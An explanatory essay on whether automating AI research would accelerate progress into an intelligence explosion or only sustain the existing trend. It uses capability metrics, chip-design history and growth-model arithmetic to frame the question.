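# Does automating AI research speed up an intelligence explosion or only sustain existing progress?

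## What is the difference between sustaining AI progress and speeding it up?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to help produce better AI systems. Frontier AI companies already do this. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, listed writing code, analysing research papers and generating training data among the tasks that AI systems already helped with. Experts disagree about how this affects the pace of progress. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some participants expected AI capabilities to accelerate rapidly, while others saw "a mundane extension of existing software tools". CSET doubted that new data would settle the matter, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Some of the disagreement arises more simply because people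 often say progress will be "faster" without saying what they are comparing it with.

The most dramatic form of speeding up is an "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) starts with a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The argument doesn't specify how long each round of design takes. People now use the term to mean that AI systems improve AI so effectively that each round of progress comes faster than the last.

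Recursive self-improvement is a broader concept than an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term to any process in which AI helps to build better AI, including cases where people still do nearly all the work, where the help only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, and where the gains soon fade. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs its successor with no human intervention. Under Forethought's definition, someone can consistently believe that recursive self-improvement has begun and that no explosion will follow. An explosion depends on each improvement adding more to research capacity than the growing difficulty of the next one takes away.

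### What AI research consists of

AI R&D (research and development) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to test. They design experiments, which means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. They then run the experiments, which can mean starting a program and waiting, or spreading the job across many machines and watching for failures. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Training runs, the long computations that produce models, need close monitoring when they are large, and staff rely on rules of thumb and make corrections as they go. They use evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to judge whether an idea worked.

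AI tools have not reached all of these stages equally. Chan and colleagues point to large gains in coding but find little data on how well AI systems help to monitor and repair training runs. They also cite an early experiment on choosing research ideas by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and sometimes beat human experts. A company whose models write most of its code has therefore automated much of one activity but may have automated much less of the others. People can also end up spending less time writing experiments and more time checking that an AI system designed and ran them correctly.

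### Where progress comes from and how to measure it

A new model can be better than the last one because it was trained with more computing power ("compute") or because better methods got more out of the same compute. Improvement in methods is usually called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and calls the name a bit misleading because it covers better data as well as better algorithms.

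The two sources multiply. Suppose a developer trains this year's model with four times the compute of last year's, and suppose better methods mean that any given capability now takes a third of the compute it took before. The new model should then be about as capable as one that last year's methods would have produced with twelve times the compute. Effective compute is this product:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

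Research makes algorithms more efficient, but effective compute also depends on the amount of physical compute, which depends mostly on chips, electricity and money. A company could therefore double the speed of its research, and its effective compute would still grow at less than double the old rate.

It is uncertain how much of the growth comes from algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) treats as standard the estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That estimate covers pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes the later stages, is 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached, which may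 differ from the rate at which methods improve at the frontier.

Effective compute is an input to capability. To measure capability itself, researchers often use one of two metrics. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the method, estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough models have taken more than one of them. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and scores everything else relative to those two.

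The time horizon, a measure introduced by the non-profit evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, regardless of how long the model takes. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a time horizon refers to something outside the tests that a reader can picture, whereas the ECI does not but can combine many more benchmarks.

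A steady pace means the same number of points every year on the ECI and the same doubling time on the time horizon. A horizon that goes from one hour to two to four to eight at equal intervals has therefore not accelerated, although each step is longer than the one before. A doubled horizon also does not mean that AI does twice as much of the work. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that some tasks are worth handing over only at success rates above 98%, and that a model needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that each take more human labour to repair.

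Both measures are also biased in what they can test. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that benchmarks favour problems with automatically checkable answers, and that developers train their models on such problems. Gains on these problems may not carry over to judging which research questions are worth asking. This does not make the scores wrong, but it means that any "pace of progress" depends on the measure used.

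### Three comparisons

People who say AI research is "speeding up" may mean that progress is faster than in the past, that it is faster than it would be if researchers had no AI tools, or that its pace keeps rising year after year.

Take an invented index of AI capability that gained 15 points a year before AI tools came into use. Research has since grown harder, and without the tools the index would now gain only 10 points a year. Here are three things that might happen once researchers have them:

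| | Gain per year before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Each year without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustaining | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| One-off speed-up | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Compounding acceleration | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 10 |

With sustaining, the tools make progress one and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, so the index gains 45 points over three years instead of 30. A chart of the index doesn't reveal this effect, because it shows only a straight line. With a one-off speed-up, the line bends once and then runs straight at a steeper angle. Only compounding acceleration, where each improvement speeds up the next, resembles what Good had in mind.

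The one-off speed-up and the compounding acceleration produce the same pace in year 1, so a doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or come from a useful tool whose effect then levels off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses separate parameters for the two in its model of AI research after full automation. One sets how much faster software progress becomes at the moment of automation, compared with the recent pace. The other determines whether the pace then accelerates or decelerates as AI progress feeds back on itself.

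A faster pace than in the past also doesn't show what caused the increase. The index might have gained 25 points in year 1 even without AI tools, because companies had bought far more computing power. A gain of 30 would then still be double the old pace of 15, but the tools would account for only 5 of the 15 extra points.

Now let research get harder still. Last year the index gained 15 points; this year, with more automation than ever, it gains 12, and without the tools it would have gained 8. One observer reports that progress has slowed as automation has spread, which is true, since 12 is less than 15. Another reports that automation speeds progress up by half, which is also true, since 12 is one and a half times 8. If the first observer shortens the claim to "automation slows progress" and the second to "automation speeds progress", they appear to contradict each other over data on which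 they agree entirely. (The shorter version of the first claim is also worse than the original, because it turns a sequence of events into a cause.)

Definitions can also presuppose an answer. CSET uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. By that definition, automation always speeds research up relative to a world without it, and a tool that wasted researchers' time would not count as automation. Chan and colleagues use the term for AI carrying out parts of the research process, whatever the effect, so the effect remains an open question.

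Each comparison requires different evidence. Comparing today's pace with the past requires only a trustworthy measure and a sensible choice of baseline years, because past scores are on record. Comparing it with the pace AI companies would reach today without AI tools requires experiments, surveys or models, because nobody can observe that pace directly. Claiming that progress compounds requires either several years of rising pace or a good reason to think that each speedup will keep leading to further speedups.

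### Why labour uplift and research productivity are different quantities

Much of the evidence about AI tools concerns their effect on people's output. This effect is called labour uplift, the factor by which people would have to work faster, without AI, to get as much done as they do with it. The definition follows Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which responds to a productivity figure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A company has an uplift of four if it would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have its staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding.

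Several other measures are also called uplift. One is how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI. In a May note, METR (2026) showed why this measure tends to overstate the gain in value. People take on more of the work that AI speeds up, and the time that extra work would once have taken exceeds what it is worth. For example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer makes eight of them alongside the four documents. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, at about 41% if value is the square root of documents times code changes. If AI makes one kind of task five times faster, the same calculation gives 67% for the old tasks,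 200% for the new ones and 124% for value.

Even a correct figure for labour uplift is not the pace of progress. It refers to a world without AI, and so it can stand well above one while progress runs no faster than before, as in the sustaining case. Labour is also only one input. Research needs experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas, and new models need training compute besides. Redwood Research estimates that research speed rises with labour uplift to the power 0.55 when experiment compute stays fixed. A fourfold uplift then makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. If algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress and training compute the rest, overall progress becomes

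⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75 times as fast.

The exponent is a judgement, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well. Those values would give a result of roughly 1.3 or 2.1, so even an exact measurement of uplift would leave the pace of progress uncertain. When METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026, staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's in-house version of the ECI was rising at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff figures as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not amount to a company-wide acceleration.

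Research productivity is progress per unit of research input, so its value depends on what counts as input. Suppose the invented index gains 15 points in each of two years at a company with 1,000 researchers. Their salaries stay at $1 billion, while spending on AI labour and computing rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. The pace of progress and progress per researcher stay the same, but progress per dollar halves because total spending doubles. Conversely, if progress per dollar stayed the same and the company doubled its spending, the pace would double.

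## Why might AI-assisted programming only keep the existing curve going?

Some people think that new tools have always done little more than offset the growing difficulty of research, and that AI-assisted programming is the latest instance. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers made past progress with tools that kept getting better.
2. Each further step of progress takes more research than the one before.
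3. The trend of past progress therefore already includes the gains from better tools, and without those gains it would have flattened.
4. New tools may be just what the trend needs in order to continue.
5. Anyone who extends the trend and then adds something for the new tools counts their effect twice.

Programmers had labour-saving tools long before they had AI. Compilers spared them from writing instructions for each machine by hand, and shared libraries from rewriting the same routines. People who extrapolate from past progress in computing don't add an extra boost for compilers, because compilers contributed to that progress.

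The invented index gains 15 points a year. Suppose that the number of researchers and their computing power stay fixed, research gets 10% harder every year, and better tools make researchers 10% more productive every year. The last two effects cancel, so the index keeps gaining 15 points a year. If a new AI assistant makes researchers 10% more productive, the index still gains 15 points, because the assistant is that year's usual improvement. A forecast of 16.5 points would count that improvement twice. If the assistant makes researchers 32% more productive instead, the index gains 15 × 1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 18 points, because only the part of the gain beyond the usual 10% speeds up progress.

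This balance may not hold in the future. Tools could start to add more than they used to, or research could get harder more quickly. The argument is a good reason not to add the full effect of AI tools to a forecast, but it doesn't justify leaving the effect out entirely.

### Steady and accelerating curves

The simplest version of the argument assumes steady exponential growth, in which the yearly gain is proportional to the current level. Tools that help to build better tools could produce this pattern, so steady exponential growth may already include their feedback. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". CITP regards Moore's law, the decades-long exponential growth in computing power, as the best historical analogy for machine intelligence.

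Chipmaking also gained a remarkable new tool that didn't speed up progress. Extreme ultraviolet lithography uses light of very short wavelength to print finer features on chips, but *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* notes that it didn't accelerate Moore's law. The essay says AI that improves AI might likewise only "eke out the existing pace a bit longer", though it also considers it possible that progress would double for several years. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written in 2025, applies similar reasoning to language models. It describes progress in their measured capabilities as continuing rather than accelerating, with growing computing power maintaining the pace. Superhuman coding might then sustain rapid progress for another few years before returns run out.

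In another version of this argument, the curve was already bending upwards. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argues in his "law of accelerating returns" that each generation of technology helps to create the next, so the pace of progress keeps rising. Suppose some measure of technology used to double every eight years, then every four, then every two. A fall to one year would continue the pattern, even if AI research assistants caused it. Someone who takes this view can say that the world is already a century into an intelligence explosion and that AI-assisted programming is only its latest stage. That stretches the term considerably, since people did nearly all the improving for most of that century.

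If the old curve was a steady exponential, sustaining it means that the doubling time stays the same. If the curve was already accelerating, progress keeps getting faster, but no faster than the curve implied. So someone can expect dramatic acceleration and still object to adding extra acceleration to the forecast to account for AI.

Kurzweil once gave an extreme version of this argument. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking him in 2001 about a chart of Moore's law. The chart showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain at one point and a billion brains at another, with no change in the trend between them. Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would continue because of the superintelligent machines. He seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at solving problems. Yudkowsky adds that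 Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his position since.

### Was AI's help already in the trend in 2025?

In a 2025 online debate about METR's time-horizon results, one participant objected that a forecast in which AI's help pushes progress above the trend would count that help twice. The participant said that research engineers already reported working more than three times as fast with AI assistants, and that programmers' productivity had probably been growing exponentially for about two years. If so, the measured trend already included those gains and would have been a somewhat slower exponential without them. The participant also suggested leaving out models from before 2022, which would shorten the doubling time to perhaps five or six months.

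The forecaster replied that AI assistance had so far raised the pace of progress by single-digit percentages, too little to distinguish from zero in the data. AI can therefore account for little of the existing trend. If its contribution became large later, it would add to that trend, and might or might not outweigh a slowdown in the growth of computing power.

Others in the discussion doubted the threefold figure. One programmer put the gain at 1.5 times, or perhaps double in a good week, even for work on web interfaces, where AI was especially useful. Another guessed that even a real threefold gain in coding would raise algorithmic progress by only about 30%.

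The participants also disagreed about whether exponential growth in programmers' productivity settles the matter. It doesn't, because an effect can grow exponentially and still be tiny. Suppose AI makes progress 1% faster, and this effect doubles every year. After three years progress is 8% faster, which is too small a difference to detect in scattered test scores, and after five years it is 32% faster. A forecaster who drew the trend line in year three would have to add most of that 32% to it, and doing so wouldn't count the effect twice.

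The strength of this objection therefore depends on how much AI tools had already contributed when people drew the trend line. In 2025, the evidence for a large contribution was engineers' reports of their own speed, and the case for a small one also rested on judgement. The objection also weakens over time. If AI's help was negligible in early 2025 and is substantial now, the older part of the trend is a baseline with almost no AI contribution, and a rise above it would be evidence that AI is speeding up progress.

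Better tools also might not raise the pace for long because AI capability may grow with the logarithm of the resources behind it, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of capability. Resources have grown exponentially, which would make progress linear. Suppose each doubling adds 10 points to the index. The index gains 20 points a year if resources double every six months, but fewer than 7 if they double every 18 months. Growth could slow this much once budgets can no longer grow so fast and cheaper chips have to supply most of the extra computing. One rough guess is that a threefold slowdown of this kind would come sometime after 2029 to 2032. An improvement that recently took two and a half years would then take about eight.

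If research labour works like other resources, a tool that makes researchers four times as productive adds the equivalent of two doublings, or 20 points. The index gains those points once, then rises at its old pace. The pace would stay higher only if tools kept multiplying researchers' output year after year. The logarithmic relationship is a rule of thumb that fits some measures better than others. Many benchmark scores have risen roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown at least exponentially.

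### Computer chips as a test case

Computer chips are a good test of the argument because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. In its original form, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers lay out and check those transistors with software called electronic design automation.

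Chip design software dates from the early 1970s, when designers still worked at drafting tables and cut layouts out of film, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002). Each new generation of tools solved a problem but added complexity. Kahng and Koushanfar's *Evolving EDA Beyond its E-Roots* credits five decades of design software with raising designers' productivity "by many orders of magnitude". Even so, the tools never caught up with the number of transistors available. EEJournal (2013) joked that every industry presentation opened with the same slides, which showed that number rising faster than the number a talented engineer could use.

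Figures from SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers, make it possible to see both effects at once. Lecture slides on nanoHUB (2023) reproduce them for the years 1997 to 2002:

| | 1997 | 2002 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the chip | 13 million | 130 million | 58% |
| Design staff | 210 | 800 | 31% |
| Transistors per member of staff | 62,000 | 163,000 | 21% |

Chip designers became 2.6 times as productive between 1997 and 2002. At 1997 productivity, the 2002 chip would have needed 2,100 people. The tools and methods behind the gain reduced that number by 1,300, but the design team still almost quadrupled.

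*Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, by Kahng, Lee and Li, reports an industry cost model's estimate that designing a chip for a portable consumer device cost $45.4 million in 2013. The model also estimates that the same chip would have cost $1 billion, or 22 times as much, without the advances in design technology since 2000. If there were no advances after 2013, the cost would reach $3.4 billion by 2028. The model assigns a productivity gain to each new technique, and some of those gains were forecasts, so its estimates are less reliable than they look. If they are roughly right, chip designers needed a constant supply of better tools just to keep costs under control.

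Moore's law depends on both chip design and manufacturers' ability to make transistors smaller. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured the research behind the whole trend. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of transistor numbers divided by the effective number of researchers.

They use a constant growth rate of 35% a year, continuously compounded, which is the same as doubling every two years. To calculate the effective number of researchers, they divide the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The result is the number of people the money could have hired, although some of it was spent on equipment and materials. An advantage of using spending is that less talented researchers, who earn less, also count for less.

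Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold, while the growth rate of transistor numbers stayed the same. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate per effective researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year. Transistor numbers doubled 21 or 22 times in that period, which implies that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before.

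How far research productivity has fallen depends on whose research is counted. It falls by a factor of 8 when Bloom and colleagues include only the share of each firm's research that its patents connect with semiconductors, and by a factor of 26 with a broader count. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas. Even if the growth rate of research effort is halved to allow for this, which Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme adjustment, productivity still falls by a factor of about 4.

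Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is more than 30 million times as dense, and the next doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people than the first did. Exponential growth is also an odd thing to treat as normal. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. The objection matters to whether researchers have become less effective. It doesn't affect the point that AI might only sustain existing progress, because people extrapolate the exponential trend, and keeping to that trend took 18 times as much research.

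Chips therefore support the claim that tools can improve enormously without speeding up a trend. But the argument leaves out that the chip industry also needed a vast increase in research spending to sustain its trend. A steady curve in AI could likewise depend on both better tools and more research spending, though whether research productivity in AI has fallen in the same way needs separate evidence. Better tools also don't always sustain a trend. From about 2007, according to Kahng and colleagues, each new manufacturing process allowed twice as many transistors in the same area, but leading products achieved only 1.6 times as many.

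### Chip researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky thinks that the history of chips is a poor guide to AI that does research, because the people who designed the chips didn't get any faster. He first made this case in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), in reply to the claim that Moore's law must already be recursive, since chip engineers use computers. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had worked with computers from 1998, the next doubling might have taken 19 months instead of 18, and with computers from 2018 it might have taken 17. He thought this because the speed of their computers was not what limited their research.

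A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines at modest cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He admitted he had no inside knowledge of Intel. The industry's cost model is evidence against his view, at least for software, since removing 13 years of advances in design technology makes a chip 22 times as expensive to design. He probably underestimated how much chip designers already depended on earlier progress.

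His main example survives this, because it concerns engineers who *run on* computers instead of using them. Suppose that the researchers are minds simulated on the chips that they design, so that doubling the speed of the chips also doubles the speed of the researchers. Starting from the usual 18 months, they finish the first doubling in 18 months. They now think and work twice as fast, so another 18 months of work takes them nine months of calendar time. The doubling after that takes four and a half months. The total is

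18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months,

and after 36 months the speed of the chips would be infinite. (If the researchers moved to better chips continuously, without waiting for each full doubling, they would get there in about 26 months.)

This calculation leaves out rising difficulty, but the figures from Bloom and colleagues can supply it. If each doubling takes 14% more research than the last and the researchers work twice as fast, each doubling takes 1.14 ÷ 2 = 57% as long as the one before:

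| Doubling | Months, if difficulty stays the same | Months, if each doubling takes 14% more research |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 9 | 10.3 |
| Third | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fourth | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| All doublings | 36 | 42 |

If difficulty keeps rising at its historical rate, the result is delayed by only half a year, because the 14% increase that forced human researchers to multiply their numbers is small compared with a doubling of their speed. For the doubling time to stay at 18 calendar months, as Kurzweil suggested, each doubling would have to take twice as much research as the last. Yudkowsky sees no reason why chips should suddenly become that much harder to improve just as AI systems start doing the research.

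He expects physical limits to intervene long before the speed becomes infinite. The example also makes generous assumptions. Chip research involves building factories and running experiments, which would have to speed up along with the researchers' thoughts, so the 2008 version includes robots that improve at the same rate. If progress stalled for ten years' worth of research, the researchers would have to work through it at whatever speed they had already reached. A commenter on that version objected that it leaves out what even the simplest standard models of economic growth include, and that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating. The example does show that a trend produced by people working at a constant speed can't simply continue when the workers themselves speed up. Finding the general condition under which feedback outruns rising difficulty requires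 a formal model.

Yudkowsky also proposes distinguishing strong feedback from weak by imagining that researchers receive much better technology and asking how much their pace would change. If the researchers themselves run on computer chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast, but he expects almost no speedup if the researchers only use the chips. AI systems that help build AI fall between these cases, and they move towards the first as they take over more of the research.

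### What would break the argument

The argument that AI-assisted programming only sustains existing progress fails if tools begin to contribute more each year than they did while the trend was forming. In the SEMATECH figures, designers' productivity grew by 21% a year while chips grew by 58%, so tools fell well short of what chipmakers needed to keep their design teams the same size. Had productivity grown by 80% a year, the same teams could have handled chips that grew faster than Moore's law. For AI, the argument therefore depends on whether AI tools now raise researchers' output by more per year than compilers, libraries and earlier software did. Even a large gain wouldn't be enough if earlier tools brought comparable ones, though a small gain that grew rapidly would eventually be enough.

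The argument also fails if AI replaces researchers rather than only assisting them. Design software never did a chip engineer's whole job, so each increase in complexity still required more engineers. Eth and Davidson consider systems that could do the entire cycle of AI research on their own. With such systems, a company could add researchers by running more copies, and each improvement to the AI would improve the whole research staff, much as in Yudkowsky's example.

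The shift from assisting researchers to replacing them may have sudden effects. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* estimates that automating half of the tasks in AI research is roughly like having twice as many researchers, and automating 90% is like having ten times as many. Once AI does every task, progress is limited by computing power instead of the number of human researchers. We can learn little about that last step from past trends, because no earlier tool automated all of the research.

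*AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts that AI that fully automates research engineering would make AI research about five times as fast, while AI that surpasses people at every part of research would make it about 25 times as fast. A defender of the forecast, replying to Interconnects, expected closer to three times for engineering alone. All three figures are estimates. Interconnects doubts that the 25-fold speedup is near, because much of the work involves exploring messy data and acting on intuition, and because companies short of computing power are unlikely to let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. The defender replies that these obstacles show how hard it will be to build AI that can do the whole job, which *AI 2027* already accounts for by assuming that unaided people would need about five years to get from automated engineering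 to automated research.

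## When does the feedback loop outrun the rising difficulty of research?

Economists have a standard model for weighing the growth of research capacity against the rising difficulty of research. They built it to explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers kept rising. Applied to AI, the model uses A for the level of software, meaning how much work an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing, and R for research input, the total amount of research under way. The growth rate of A, written g, depends on both:

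g = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ sets how much faster software improves when research input rises. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder as software improves. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, doubling research input doubles software's growth rate, while each doubling of software cuts that rate by 44% unless research input also rises.

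The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If research input grows at a steady rate n, it pushes growth up by a proportion λn each year, while the rising difficulty pushes growth down by βg. The two cancel when λn = βg, which gives

g = r × n.

Growth returns to this rate, r × n, after a disturbance. Above it, difficulty rises faster than research input can make up for, so growth slows. Below it, research input more than makes up for the rising difficulty, so growth speeds up.

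If r = 1.2 and research input grows at n = 0.4 a year (both invented values), software grows at 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 a year. Rates here are continuously compounded, so research input rises by 49% a year and doubles about every 21 months, while software doubles about every 17 months.

### Why a fixed uplift speeds up progress only for a time

Suppose that every researcher now gets an AI assistant that doubles research input once and never improves. With λ = 1, growth doubles on the first day and then falls back:

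| Years after the doubling | Growth of software per year | Lead over progress without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | none |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.7 years |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.7 years |

The researchers keep the assistant and stay twice as productive as they would be without it. Growth falls back because they reach the harder problems sooner, and because their doubled research input still grows at only 0.4 a year. Software stays permanently about 1.7 years ahead of where it would have been. Research input would have taken that long to double without the assistant, so the lead is the same for any value of r. A fourfold uplift, which is two doublings, would put software about 3.5 years ahead.

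λ determines how quickly the lead builds up. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2 and the final lead is still 1.7 years, but growth jumps by only 23% at first and takes more than three times as long to fall back. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that the estimates by Bloom and colleagues give the ratio of the two exponents but don't show whether both are high or both are low. So r alone isn't enough to predict how large a jump in progress a new tool will cause.

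*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) reaches the same conclusion. Its model divides research into tasks for people and tasks for machines, and the machines suddenly become much better. For quantities that normally grow exponentially, such as the number of transistors on a chip, this improvement raises growth more at first than in the long run whenever progress makes further growth harder.

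The uplift has to keep growing to raise growth permanently. If it grows at a rate u, total research input grows at n + u and software at r × (n + u). An uplift that doubles every 1.7 years would double software growth in the example from 0.48 to 0.96. Adding the same amount to the uplift every year isn't enough. An uplift that goes from one to two to three to four rises by 100%, then 50%, then 33%, so it adds less to growth each year even though staff feel increasingly productive.

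### What changes when better software produces more research

So far the uplift has come from outside the model, but in a feedback loop it comes from the improving software itself. A simple way to represent this is to have AI multiply research input by A^θ, where A is the level of software and θ (theta) measures the strength of the feedback. If θ is 0, better software doesn't help research, and if θ is 1, doubling the level of software doubles research input.

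Research input now grows at n + θg, where n is the growth that would happen without better AI, for example from hiring. Putting this into g = r × (n + θg) and solving for g gives

g = r × n / (1 − r × θ).

In the example, let θ be about 0.42, so that each doubling of software adds a third to research input. The original growth of 0.48 makes research input grow by an extra 0.2 a year, which adds 0.24 to the growth of software. That extra growth adds another 0.12, then 0.06, and so on. The sum is

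0.48 + 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.06 + … = 0.96.

Each addition is r × θ times the one before, here one half. The sum is finite as long as r × θ is below 1. When it reaches 1, which in the example happens at a θ of about 0.83, the additions stop shrinking and no steady growth rate exists:

| θ | Research input added by each doubling of software | Long-run growth per year | Yearly multiplication of software |
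|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| 0.42 | 33% | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 1.71 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 3.0 | 20 |
| 0.83 | 78% | runaway | no limit |

Feedback alone doesn't produce an explosion. If θ stays at 0.42, AI helps to build better AI indefinitely, but growth only rises gradually from one steady rate to another. With λ = 1, growth would have reached only about 0.74 three years after the feedback began. For the growth rate to keep rising, θ must rise as AI takes over more of the research, or r × θ must exceed 1.

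The same feedback can also produce a steady trend. If n halves to 0.2 while θ rises to 0.42, growth becomes 1.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.48, the same as before. The feedback is sustaining progress in this case, because growth would otherwise have fallen to 0.24. An observer needs to know how n changed to distinguish this from a case where the feedback has no effect.

Small differences in θ matter more as the feedback loop gets stronger. Raising θ by 0.1 from zero adds less than 0.1 to growth, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about 1.3. A rough estimate of θ is therefore enough to forecast growth fairly confidently when the feedback is weak, but not when it is near the threshold.

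### Full automation with fixed computing

If AI systems do all of the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so θ is 1. If people add nothing and the amount of computing stays fixed, n is 0 and the threshold simplifies to r > 1.

Progress speeds up when each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows although the workforce keeps doubling. But if the number of papers rises by half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings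 take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson start from a software doubling time of one month and work through a case where progress slows and one where it accelerates. Adding r = 1 and the r = 1.2 of the earlier example gives:

| Returns to research (r) | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total |
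|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 days |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 122 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 days |

Even with an r of 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold within a year. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems when they wrote, which came partly from more and better hardware. The result depends on the initial doubling time as well as r. They expect automation to cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two, because the computing used to train a system can run a very large number of copies of it to do research.

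If computing power stays fixed, r may be lower than past data suggest. Researchers made past discoveries while their computing power was growing, and each increase let them try methods that had not worked at smaller scales. Without new hardware, they could use up the easy improvements faster. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that AI researchers could design better experiments and learn more from small ones. After allowing for fixed hardware, they put r between about 0.5 and 2, so the feedback loop may or may not outrun the rising difficulty of research.

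Whatever its starting value, r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what software can do with a given amount of hardware. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think this limit is only slightly above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. They argue that humans are the first species intelligent enough to do science and are unlikely to be the most intelligent species possible.

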